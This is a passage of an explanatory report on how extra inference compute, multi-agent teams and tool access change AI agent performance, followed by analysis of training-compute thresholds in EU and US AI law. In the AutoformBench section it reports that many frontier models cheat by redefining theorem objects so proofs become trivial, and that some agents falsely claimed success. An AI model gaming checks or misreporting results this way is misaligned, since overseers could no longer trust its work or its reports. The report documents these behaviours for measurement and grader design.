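Without feedback, neither the agent nor a user knows which submission is right, so those gains depend on the study's rule of giving credit if any submission is right. In a small pilot, a language model chose among the submissions and, on some benchmarks, recovered much of the gain that would be lost without that rule.

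### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with the same total budget split among ten shorter runs, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The last column of the table gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | Total budget in tokens | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
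| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the compute among several runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the agent just answers a question. In the other three, the agent works in a computer environment, where it builds up files and test results that a new run has to start without. Ten runs did better than one on these three only when the total compute was near the maximum tested. With less compute, each of the ten runs was too short to get far.

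The comparison probably makes breadth look better than it is on the question-answering benchmarks. Agents there usually stopped long before they ran out of tokens because they were repeating themselves, so a single run left much of its token budget unused. Ten runs could use more of it. A fairer test would compare the ten runs with a single run in which the scaffold keeps prompting the agent to look for different answers.

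More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. This has little effect on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues rechecked the grading with two stronger models and found one wrong answer marked right among 2,186, an error rate that could add at most about half a point over ten attempts. Grading errors are a bigger concern on HealthBench, where the grader's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from those of the stronger models by more than 0.2 on about a third of submissions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. But taking the best of ten scores favours errors that raise the score, so grading errors may account for some of the 28-point gain.

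Newer models gained less from breadth on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, even at the full budget. That result is based on only 12 tasks and could easily change, but Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on TerminalBench.

### How teams divide the work

In the experiments described so far, every run attempts the whole task. A team of agents can divide the task instead. Each agent is a separate model run with its own context window, and the agents exchange messages.

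Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such team, which the company built for Claude's Research feature. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 assigns searches to sub-agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 and combines their findings into a report. Anthropic found that the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, which a language model graded.

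The software developer Simon Willison quotes an example from the post in which the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the task among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for one thing at a time and failed. Willison also quotes the post on token use. Agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. By those figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so the 90.2% doesn't show how well the team would have done with the same number of tokens.

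Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including agents that debate and a chain of agents that each take one step. They gave the single agent and each team the same budget of reasoning tokens, and tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for any useful reasoning. The margin was sometimes small, as at 500 tokens, where the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debating team 38.0%.

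Equal budgets were hard to enforce. A single call to Gemini 2.5 tended to produce much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, while a team made several calls and produced more in total. Some of the teams' apparent advantage on Gemini therefore came from extra reasoning. The budgets also did not count prompts or final answers, which favoured teams because every member needs its own instructions.

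### Why messages lose information, and when that matters

Tran and Kiela back up their results with a theorem. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Because M depends on Y only through C, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. The best possible reader of C therefore does at least as well as the best possible reader of M, because it could always write the same summary for itself.

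The theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models overlook facts in long or cluttered text. When they do, the theorem no longer implies that a single agent has the advantage. Tran and Kiela predict that teams will catch up under those conditions, for instance by filtering out irrelevant material before any agent tries to answer. The theorem also puts no limit on how much computation the ideal reader uses, so it can't show which design performs better with a fixed amount of computation.

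It also does not cover a team that collects new information. In the board-member example, the sub-agents searched different companies and their messages contained facts that the single agent had never found, so M was no longer a summary of C.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams on tasks that do require acting and gathering information. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools and prompts the same:

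- **Independent:** The members work alone, and their outputs are joined together without any comparison or vote.
- **Centralised:** An orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** All members exchange messages and debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** An orchestrator directs the work, and members can also message each other.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst teams. A change of +80.8% from 34.9%, for example, means a success rate of 63.1%.

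| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
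| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%. The result depended most on whether the task could be divided into parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulation and news and a third looked at operations. A PlanCraft task, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different members, although only the crafting was necessary, and spent the rest of its effort on messages.

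Independent teams came last on five of the six benchmarks. They explore as widely as the others, but nobody compares the results to check them.

Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination raised the number of tokens needed for the same performance to between 1.6 times (independent teams) and 6.2 times (hybrid teams) that of a single agent. They gave teams and single agents the same limit on total iterations, but the teams may still have used more tokens. Extra compute may therefore explain some of the teams' gain on financial tasks, but it doesn't easily explain their losses on PlanCraft.

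They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks a team gets wrong. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their full statistical model, which also accounts for the number of tools and coordination overhead, correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. It was much weaker at predicting the success rate itself, explaining about 37% of the variation.

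The table shows exceptions to the 45% threshold. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded at 62.9% of them. On Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below 45%, the best team did almost no better. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their smaller differences could be due to chance. The strongest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models will exceed 45% on more of these tasks, so if the rule holds, teams will help on fewer of them.

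## Access to tools

Extra tokens, runs and agents give a model more chances to use the knowledge and skills it already has. A tool can supply something the model can't reliably produce by reasoning, such as today's exchange rate, the result of compiling its code, or control of a bank account. Some tools mostly raise the share of tasks an agent completes, while others mostly change how much damage or good its actions do.

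### Four things a tool can add

Search engines, databases and file readers supply information that the model lacks. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions that take persistent searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of them from memory and 12.6% when it could search the web and open pages. On 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that call for looking things up, its score rose from 8.6% to 20.5%.

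Compilers, calculators and test suites let an agent check its own work. An error message gives the agent information about the program or proof it has just written, which it couldn't have looked up beforehand.

Other tools let the agent change something outside itself, such as by sending an email, editing a live database or making a payment. Some tasks are impossible without such a tool, so having it raises the success rate on those tasks. Its larger effect is on what the agent's successes and errors can affect. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments and gets 2% of them wrong. If it can only draft them, and an employee catches nine out of ten errors, two wrong payments go out. If the agent has a payment tool and nobody reviews its work, 20 go out. Adding a checking tool that halves the agent's error rate reduces this to ten, which is five times as many as when the agent could only write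 drafts and an employee reviewed them.

Tools can also give an agent memory or let it start other agents. Files the agent writes survive when the scaffold condenses the conversation, and the agents it starts can form the teams described in the previous section. More memory doesn't always improve performance. In Rodionov's experiment, agents based on GPT-5.5 that first played seven tutorial mazes scored lower on a target maze than those that went straight to it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tutorials helped at one effort level and had smaller, mixed effects at a higher one.

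The same tool can do several of these jobs. An agent with a code interpreter may be able to fetch a web page, test a program or delete a file. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study of 177,436 agent tools, sorts tools by their direct effect into perception, reasoning and action, and counts running code as action. In a closed sandbox, though, running code changes nothing of value, and the agent uses the interpreter mainly to check its work. An interpreter connected to a live system gives the agent the same reach as in run C in the example of the company with a security flaw.

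### Writing proofs without a compiler

AutoformBench, the benchmark of Lean proofs that Arnal and colleagues used to study repeated runs, also shows how much checking tools contribute. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources in advanced mathematics, mostly university course notes. Human experts wrote each theorem in Lean and left the proof blank. They chose theorems that Mathlib, Lean's main library, doesn't cover directly, so the agent usually has to build definitions and intermediate results before it can prove the theorem.

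Each task comes as a folder that holds the formal statement and the textbook passage with its informal proof. The agent can read and edit files there. It also has three tools specific to Lean:

- **REPL:** a scratchpad that runs short pieces of Lean code and returns the result.
- **Build:** a command that compiles the whole solution and lists the errors.
- **Loogle:** a search engine for Mathlib.

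The agent has no internet access, and spending is capped at $200 per task. Arnal and colleagues report that many frontier models tend to cheat, for instance by redefining the objects in a theorem so that it becomes trivial. The grader therefore copies only the agent's proof files into a fresh folder, confirms that the theorem statement hasn't changed, and has Lean check the proof. A second, independent checker then checks the proof again.

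Arnal and colleagues compared this full setup with a single request on the 230 tasks that have one blank to fill. In the single request, the model received the same problem and textbook passage but had to write the proof in one reply, without tools or revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% of the tasks with a single request and 70.9% as a full agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1.3% and 64.3%, respectively.

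The low scores are less surprising given the length of the proofs. GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions to these tasks had a median length of about 270 lines. If each line independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 270-line proof will be entirely right only about 6.6% of the time. The nine problems that Sol or Gemini solved in one request were easy, and all nine models in the study also solved them with tools. Working as an agent, Sol needed a median of 19 turns on the six problems it also solved in one request, compared with 102 on a typical success.

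The single request removed the loop, the chance to revise and most of the tokens as well as the tools, so the comparison can't isolate what the tools contributed. Arnal and colleagues therefore kept the loop and the $200 limit and removed the three Lean tools, singly and in combination, on the 72 problems they had used for repeated runs. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
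|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No REPL | 45 | 36 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| No build | 39 | 24 |
| Neither REPL nor build | 4 | 1 |
| File access only | 1 | 1 |

Each reduced set of tools had only one run, so differences of one or two problems mean little. The collapse in the last two rows is far too large to be chance. An agent with file access could still reread the textbook, reason at length and rewrite its proof as often as it liked, and it solved 1 problem in 72. That is no better than the single request, although the panel also includes tasks with several blanks, which are harder. The loop and its tokens seem to have added very little until they came with results from Lean. (The spending limit was the same in every row, but an agent with no way to test its proof may have stopped sooner.)

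### Tools that stand in for one another

Removing the REPL alone did not reduce the number of problems Sol solved, and removing build alone reduced it by about four. If these effects simply added up, Sol would have solved about 40 problems with both tools removed. It solved only four, because either tool can mostly substitute for the other.

The run records show that without build, Sol used the REPL to reconstruct the build command on 26 of the 72 problems. Without Loogle, it searched the library by opening files, and its median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55 per run. Gemini was less successful at replacing build, so it lost 12 to 14 problems, compared with Sol's 4 or 5.

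Removing a tool can also raise costs while barely lowering the score. Gemini solved almost as many problems without the REPL as with it, but on the problems it solved both ways, its median spending was about 1.84 times as high without the REPL. Sol's spending did not rise by a comparable amount.

An experiment that removes one tool but leaves its substitutes therefore underestimates the value of what the tool does. Likewise, a deployer can't stop an agent from doing something by blocking one tool if the agent has substitutes. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login details, or a code interpreter with an access key. Blocking the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

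Executable feedback also helps an agent report accurately whether it has finished. In the main AutoformBench runs, 2,959 of 2,969 final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" matched the grader's result, and the ten mistakes were all false claims of success. The coding agents that built statistical models, described earlier, were much less accurate about their own results. The two experiments differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be that a Lean proof either compiles or doesn't, while the quality of a statistical model leaves more room for wishful judgement.

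### Tools that add little

A tool for finding information adds little when the model already knows the information. Arnal and colleagues ran two models on all 341 problems with and without the textbook passage. The models opened the passage in more than 93% of the runs where it was available, but it made little difference to their results. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 problems with it and 200 without, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Sometimes the book gave the agent a useful plan. For example, Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem in complex analysis only when it could follow the book's argument. On another problem, Opus 5 got stuck following the book's approach and found a proof only when it didn't have the book.

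In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against crediting tools for an agent's success. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open-source agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge an image or do calculations. In one example, an agent was asked what material a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote a program that only reloaded and displayed the original photograph, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

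Guo and colleagues compared each agent with two alternatives: the same model instructed not to write code, and a separate model trained on similar data without any tool use. At least one alternative also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. Having two alternatives makes such overlap more likely, since either may get a question right by luck, but average scores also barely depended on tools.

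They then looked only at questions where the agent had called a tool, and compared its answers with those it gave when told not to use tools.

| Result on questions with a tool call | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong only with tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tool calls corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Guo and colleagues also tested DeepEyesV2 by keeping its tool requests but replacing every result with an empty placeholder. Whether the agent answered correctly stayed the same on 83 to 94% of questions, depending on the type of task. The match was slightly weaker when they kept the results and deleted the requests. For this agent, making the call seems to have mattered at least as much as reading the result, while Thyme showed the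 opposite pattern.

These results don't conflict with AutoformBench. A cropped photograph contains nothing that wasn't in the original, so cropping helps only a model that overlooks details in the full picture. In principle a model could also work out by reasoning whether a Lean proof will compile, but the single-request results show that models rarely get long proofs right that way. Guo and colleagues conclude that their two agents had learned how to call tools more reliably than they had learned when a call would change the answer. This evidence comes from two agents answering questions about images, so it supports few conclusions about agents such as Sol that write and test long programs.

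Useful information has no effect unless the agent acts on it. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) altered the surgical history in cancer patients' records and scored whether six models changed their treatment advice accordingly. The models worked first without tools, from a summary of the whole record, and then as agents that could open one section at a time. Five of the six scored higher as agents, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. The sixth, GPT-5.4, opened the same sections as the others but scored 5% both times.

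Turk's comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the agents' instructions and the amount of text they could read at once also changed. Some of the altered records also made no medical sense, so a model might reasonably have ignored those changes. Medical professionals who checked a sample found this problem in 29 of the 49 records with a changed surgical history.

### Too many tools

Models have more trouble picking the right tool from a long list of tool descriptions. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured this with agents that operate a desktop computer. The agents could always click and type, and the researchers added 158 tools for particular programs. For example, installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps by mouse and keyboard but only one with the right tool. Human reviewers judged that at least one tool would save effort on 250 of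 the 361 tasks.

By default, the scaffold showed the model only the tools for the program in use. With that filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 24.9% of the 250 tasks within 15 steps, up from 6.3% with clicking and typing alone. When Jia and colleagues removed the filter and offered all 158 tools at once, the figure fell to 18.0%. This removed more than a third of the gain from the tools, but the agent still did much better than without the tools.

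The model also completed a smaller share of the 250 tasks by using a tool (12.4%, down from 20.4%). Jia and colleagues attribute this to the length of the descriptions, which made the model less likely to use tools. Across all tasks, the model took fewer steps on average (8.8 instead of 11.4), so it wasn't simply running out of them.

These results come from one model from 2025, and its scores were sensitive to details that should not matter. Its success rate on the 111 tasks where no tool was expected to save effort rose from 9.9% to 18.0% when the filtered tool descriptions were put in random order. Either the order of the list strongly affects the results or they vary a lot between runs, so the exact size of the overload effect is uncertain.

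### How tools and compute interact

A tool can save compute by doing in one step what would otherwise take several. OSWorld-MCP tested agents with and without the extra tools, at limits of 15 and 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of all tasks completed.

| Model | 15 steps, no extra tools | 15 steps, tools | 50 steps, no extra tools | 50 steps, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
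| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did better with tools and a 15-step limit than with a 50-step limit and no tools. Claude Sonnet 4, which was already good at operating the computer by mouse and keyboard, gained more from the extra steps than from the tools. With tools, Qwen2.5-VL did no better at 50 steps than at 15, and it was the weakest of the four models when all had tools and 50 steps.

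Like a larger token budget, a higher limit on tool calls helps only if the agent uses the extra calls. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different limits on BrowseComp, each applied separately to searches and to opening pages.

| Allowance per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 calls | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
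| 100 calls | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 calls, with a running count | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

When the limit rose from 10 to 100 calls per tool, the agent made less than twice as many searches. It stopped after around 14 on average because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and nothing in its context showed how many calls were left. Liu and colleagues then had the scaffold add a note after each tool result, giving the number of calls used and remaining and brief advice on how to use them. With the note and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no note, at roughly two thirds of the cost.

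At the 100-call limit, the note raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. A difference of that size could be chance in a single comparison, but the note helped in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

A more elaborate scaffold made much better use of the same allowance. It had the agent plan its searches, check each proposed answer against every clue in the question, and decide whether to continue, change direction or start again. When the agent stopped at the first answer that passed this check, it scored 18.7%, compared with 15.4% without the checking step. When it spent the rest of its allowance on further attempts, it scored 24.6%, nearly twice the accuracy of the ordinary agent. Some of that gain comes from making more calls, but the scaffold also beat a majority vote over repeated runs of the ordinary agent when both made a similar number of calls.

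All of these were 2025 models that searched the web. The newer models on AutoformBench still often stopped early, even with good tools. Of 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the agent gave up, and failed runs cost an average of about $57 out of the permitted $200. Arnal and colleagues normally told agents to keep working if they reported failure before spending 10% of their budget. This helped some models, producing 41 extra proofs for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 17 for Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 got the same instruction in 134 runs but solved none of those problems, so its extra work evidently only added to the cost.

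How long an agent can persist in this way depends on its memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 79 of its 180 successful proofs within its first context window. It finished the other 101 after the scaffold had summarised the conversation at least once, with its proof files still in the folder. GPT-6 Astra finished all 281 of its proofs in its first window.

The effort setting matters too, even when the tools stay the same. Arnal and colleagues reran four models on all 341 problems at lower effort:

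| Model | Change in effort | Solved at higher effort | Solved at lower effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh to medium | 201 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | high to medium | 179 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 5 | max to high | 211 | 204 |
| Claude Fable 5 | max to high | 181 | 181 |

Sol lost 43% of its solutions at lower effort, even though every tool was still available, so a list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to its ability without the effort setting. The Claude models were lowered only to high effort and the other two to medium, and providers define these levels differently, so the results don't show that the Claude models need less reasoning.

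### Which tools agents have in practice

No public source records every tool call that agents make, so Stein's study looks at the tools that developers publish and download. It covers tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. Stein collected 19,388 servers from public sites, with data up to February 2026, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify their tools. When the model labelled a tool as perception, reasoning or action, human experts agreed 81% of the time.

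Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, though they make up only 36% of the tools that developers have published. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act.

An agent's actions are harder to predict when it uses a general-purpose tool. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one obvious use and one obvious risk, as Stein points out, while an agent can use a browser to download either a file it needs or malware.

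Software development and other IT work still account for most of this activity, with 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched action tools to occupations, using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most tools belong to occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more tools than would be expected for such high-stakes work. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools for processing images but none for authorising prescriptions.

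The download figures are a rough measure of use. They count installations instead of calls, cover only about a fifth of the servers, and leave out private tools and the ready-made connections in products such as Claude's chat application. Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so one download of a server with a dozen action tools adds a dozen uses, even if an agent calls only one of them. The shift towards action is probably too large to be just a product of this method, but the 65% doesn't measure the share of agents' actual calls that change something.

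Other figures Stein cites suggest many organisations were still cautious. In a survey of people who build and run agents, 68% limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, tool calling accounted for about 15% of all tokens by late 2025.

Agents are also starting to produce tools. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein notes that counting public tools will stop being informative if agents write their own as needed. Sol did this on a small scale when it rebuilt its missing build command.

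## Trading inference compute for training compute

The main laws on advanced AI cover models based on their training compute, so they can miss a model that was trained with less compute but compensates by using more at inference. Published estimates suggest that extra inference compute can substitute for a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute on many tasks, and for a larger increase in mathematics and coding.

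### The thresholds and their status

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the EU's AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider can still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). Fines became possible on 2 August 2026 and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

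According to Ord, California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, combines a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue test. The federal Executive Order 14110 used the same compute threshold and required developers to report on their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months.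 Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The Commission lets providers estimate training compute with a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. This uncertainty is small compared with the factors of ten discussed in this section.

### The case for counting training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors on the data they learn to predict. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and more people come to rely on them.

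Training compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares small firms. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can adjust a model to score worse on a particular benchmark, but with a given training method, cutting the compute makes the model itself less capable.

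Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute predicts loss imperfectly, loss predicts capability imperfectly, and capability predicts risk imperfectly. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5. They therefore want the compute threshold to serve only as an initial filter. Models above it would get evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. The EU already does something similar with large online platforms, which must assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users.

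A filter of this kind can tolerate false alarms, because later evaluations will clear a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious problem, because nobody has to evaluate models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler knew that improvements made after pre-training, the main training run, could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They wanted evaluations to include such improvements, but their scheme requires those evaluations only for models that have already passed the threshold.

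### The exchange rate

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated how far inference compute can replace training compute. According to the summary in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a developer can get the same performance with about a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference.

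Developers can trade training compute for inference compute only within limits. On a chart of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that give the same performance form a rough L. Near the bend, a developer can use less of one and make up for it with more of the other. Along the arms, this stops working, either because the model has too little training for any amount of inference compute to bring it up to the required level, or because it has too little inference compute for further training to help much.

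Later estimates express the trade in different ways, so the table converts them to the extra inference compute needed to cut training compute by a factor of ten. The last row comes from the February 2025 version of Ord's paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

| Estimate | Orders of magnitude traded | Extra inference per tenfold saving in training |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 1–2 of inference for about 1 of training | 10 to 100 times |
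| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 2–3 for about 2 | 10 to 32 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 5–6 for 3–4 | 18 to 100 times |
| *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, rule of thumb | 1 for 0.7 | 27 times |

The later estimates all draw on Villalobos and Atkinson's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also provide more information about the rate of exchange than about its limits. Pistillo and Villalobos expect performance on most tasks to level off once inference has replaced about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Inference can replace more training compute in mathematics and coding. In one coding experiment they cite, a thousandfold increase in inference compute was equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. That experiment used best-of-n selection, so the gain depends on having a reliable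 checker.

### Ruiloba Portilla's test

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off on newer models in August 2026. He did the work on a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He combined benchmark results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of four benchmarks, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

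Using more tokens brought diminishing returns for models from every half-year release period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could also use more tokens before their scores peaked. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens didn't consistently rise or fall over time. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget.

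Ruiloba Portilla's worked example uses GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, rather than the 1.4 he reports. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two.

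Both numbers in the example are less precise than they appear. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so a model from the 10^24 group and one from the 10^25 group could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. For most closed models, the training compute is also an estimate.

Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute the smaller model needs, because a larger model does more computation per token. Under the usual rule for using training compute efficiently, developers increase parameters and training data in proportion, so ten times the training compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large. If the models in the example followed that rule, 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the inference compute. The trade would then take less extra inference compute than Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

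Most of the analysis also compares different models rather than one model at different budgets. A cleaner comparison in the same study uses OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversation with customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more from extra tokens on harder tasks. If so, extra inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute on the tasks that would worry a regulator most. But each estimate of the gain from extra tokens rests on only two effort levels, and the pattern across benchmarks is weak.

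Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for a ceiling also comes mainly from question answering, mathematics problems and reading long documents. AISI's cyber agents kept improving at budgets far beyond the point where agents answering medical questions levelled off, so a plateau on GPQA is weak evidence of how much extra inference could improve a small model's hacking. He also left out repeated attempts, which can help more when a program can check the results.

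### Can inference defeat a threshold?

Ord argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute, though this is an illustration, not a measurement. By the rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute replaces 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, the model would reach about 10^26.8, close to his figure. This assumes the rate holds throughout. If the trade-off stopped after two orders of magnitude of training compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos expect for most tasks, the model would reach only 10^26.

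A much smaller trade is enough to get around the EU threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs to gain the equivalent of one order of magnitude of training compute to match one trained with 10^25, which took 14 times as many tokens in the GPQA example. All the estimates in the table allow a trade of that size. Ord's larger claim depends on tasks where returns to inference compute continue for much longer, and he accepts that current methods often plateau.

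Whether this undermines the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to find the most capable models at a given time still works reasonably well, because those models also gain from extra inference. Ruiloba Portilla's results support that use. A threshold meant to guarantee that no model below it can do some dangerous thing fails once extra inference lets one of those models do it. MIRI's proposed ban is closer to the second kind, so the trade-off is a bigger problem for the ban than for a reporting rule.

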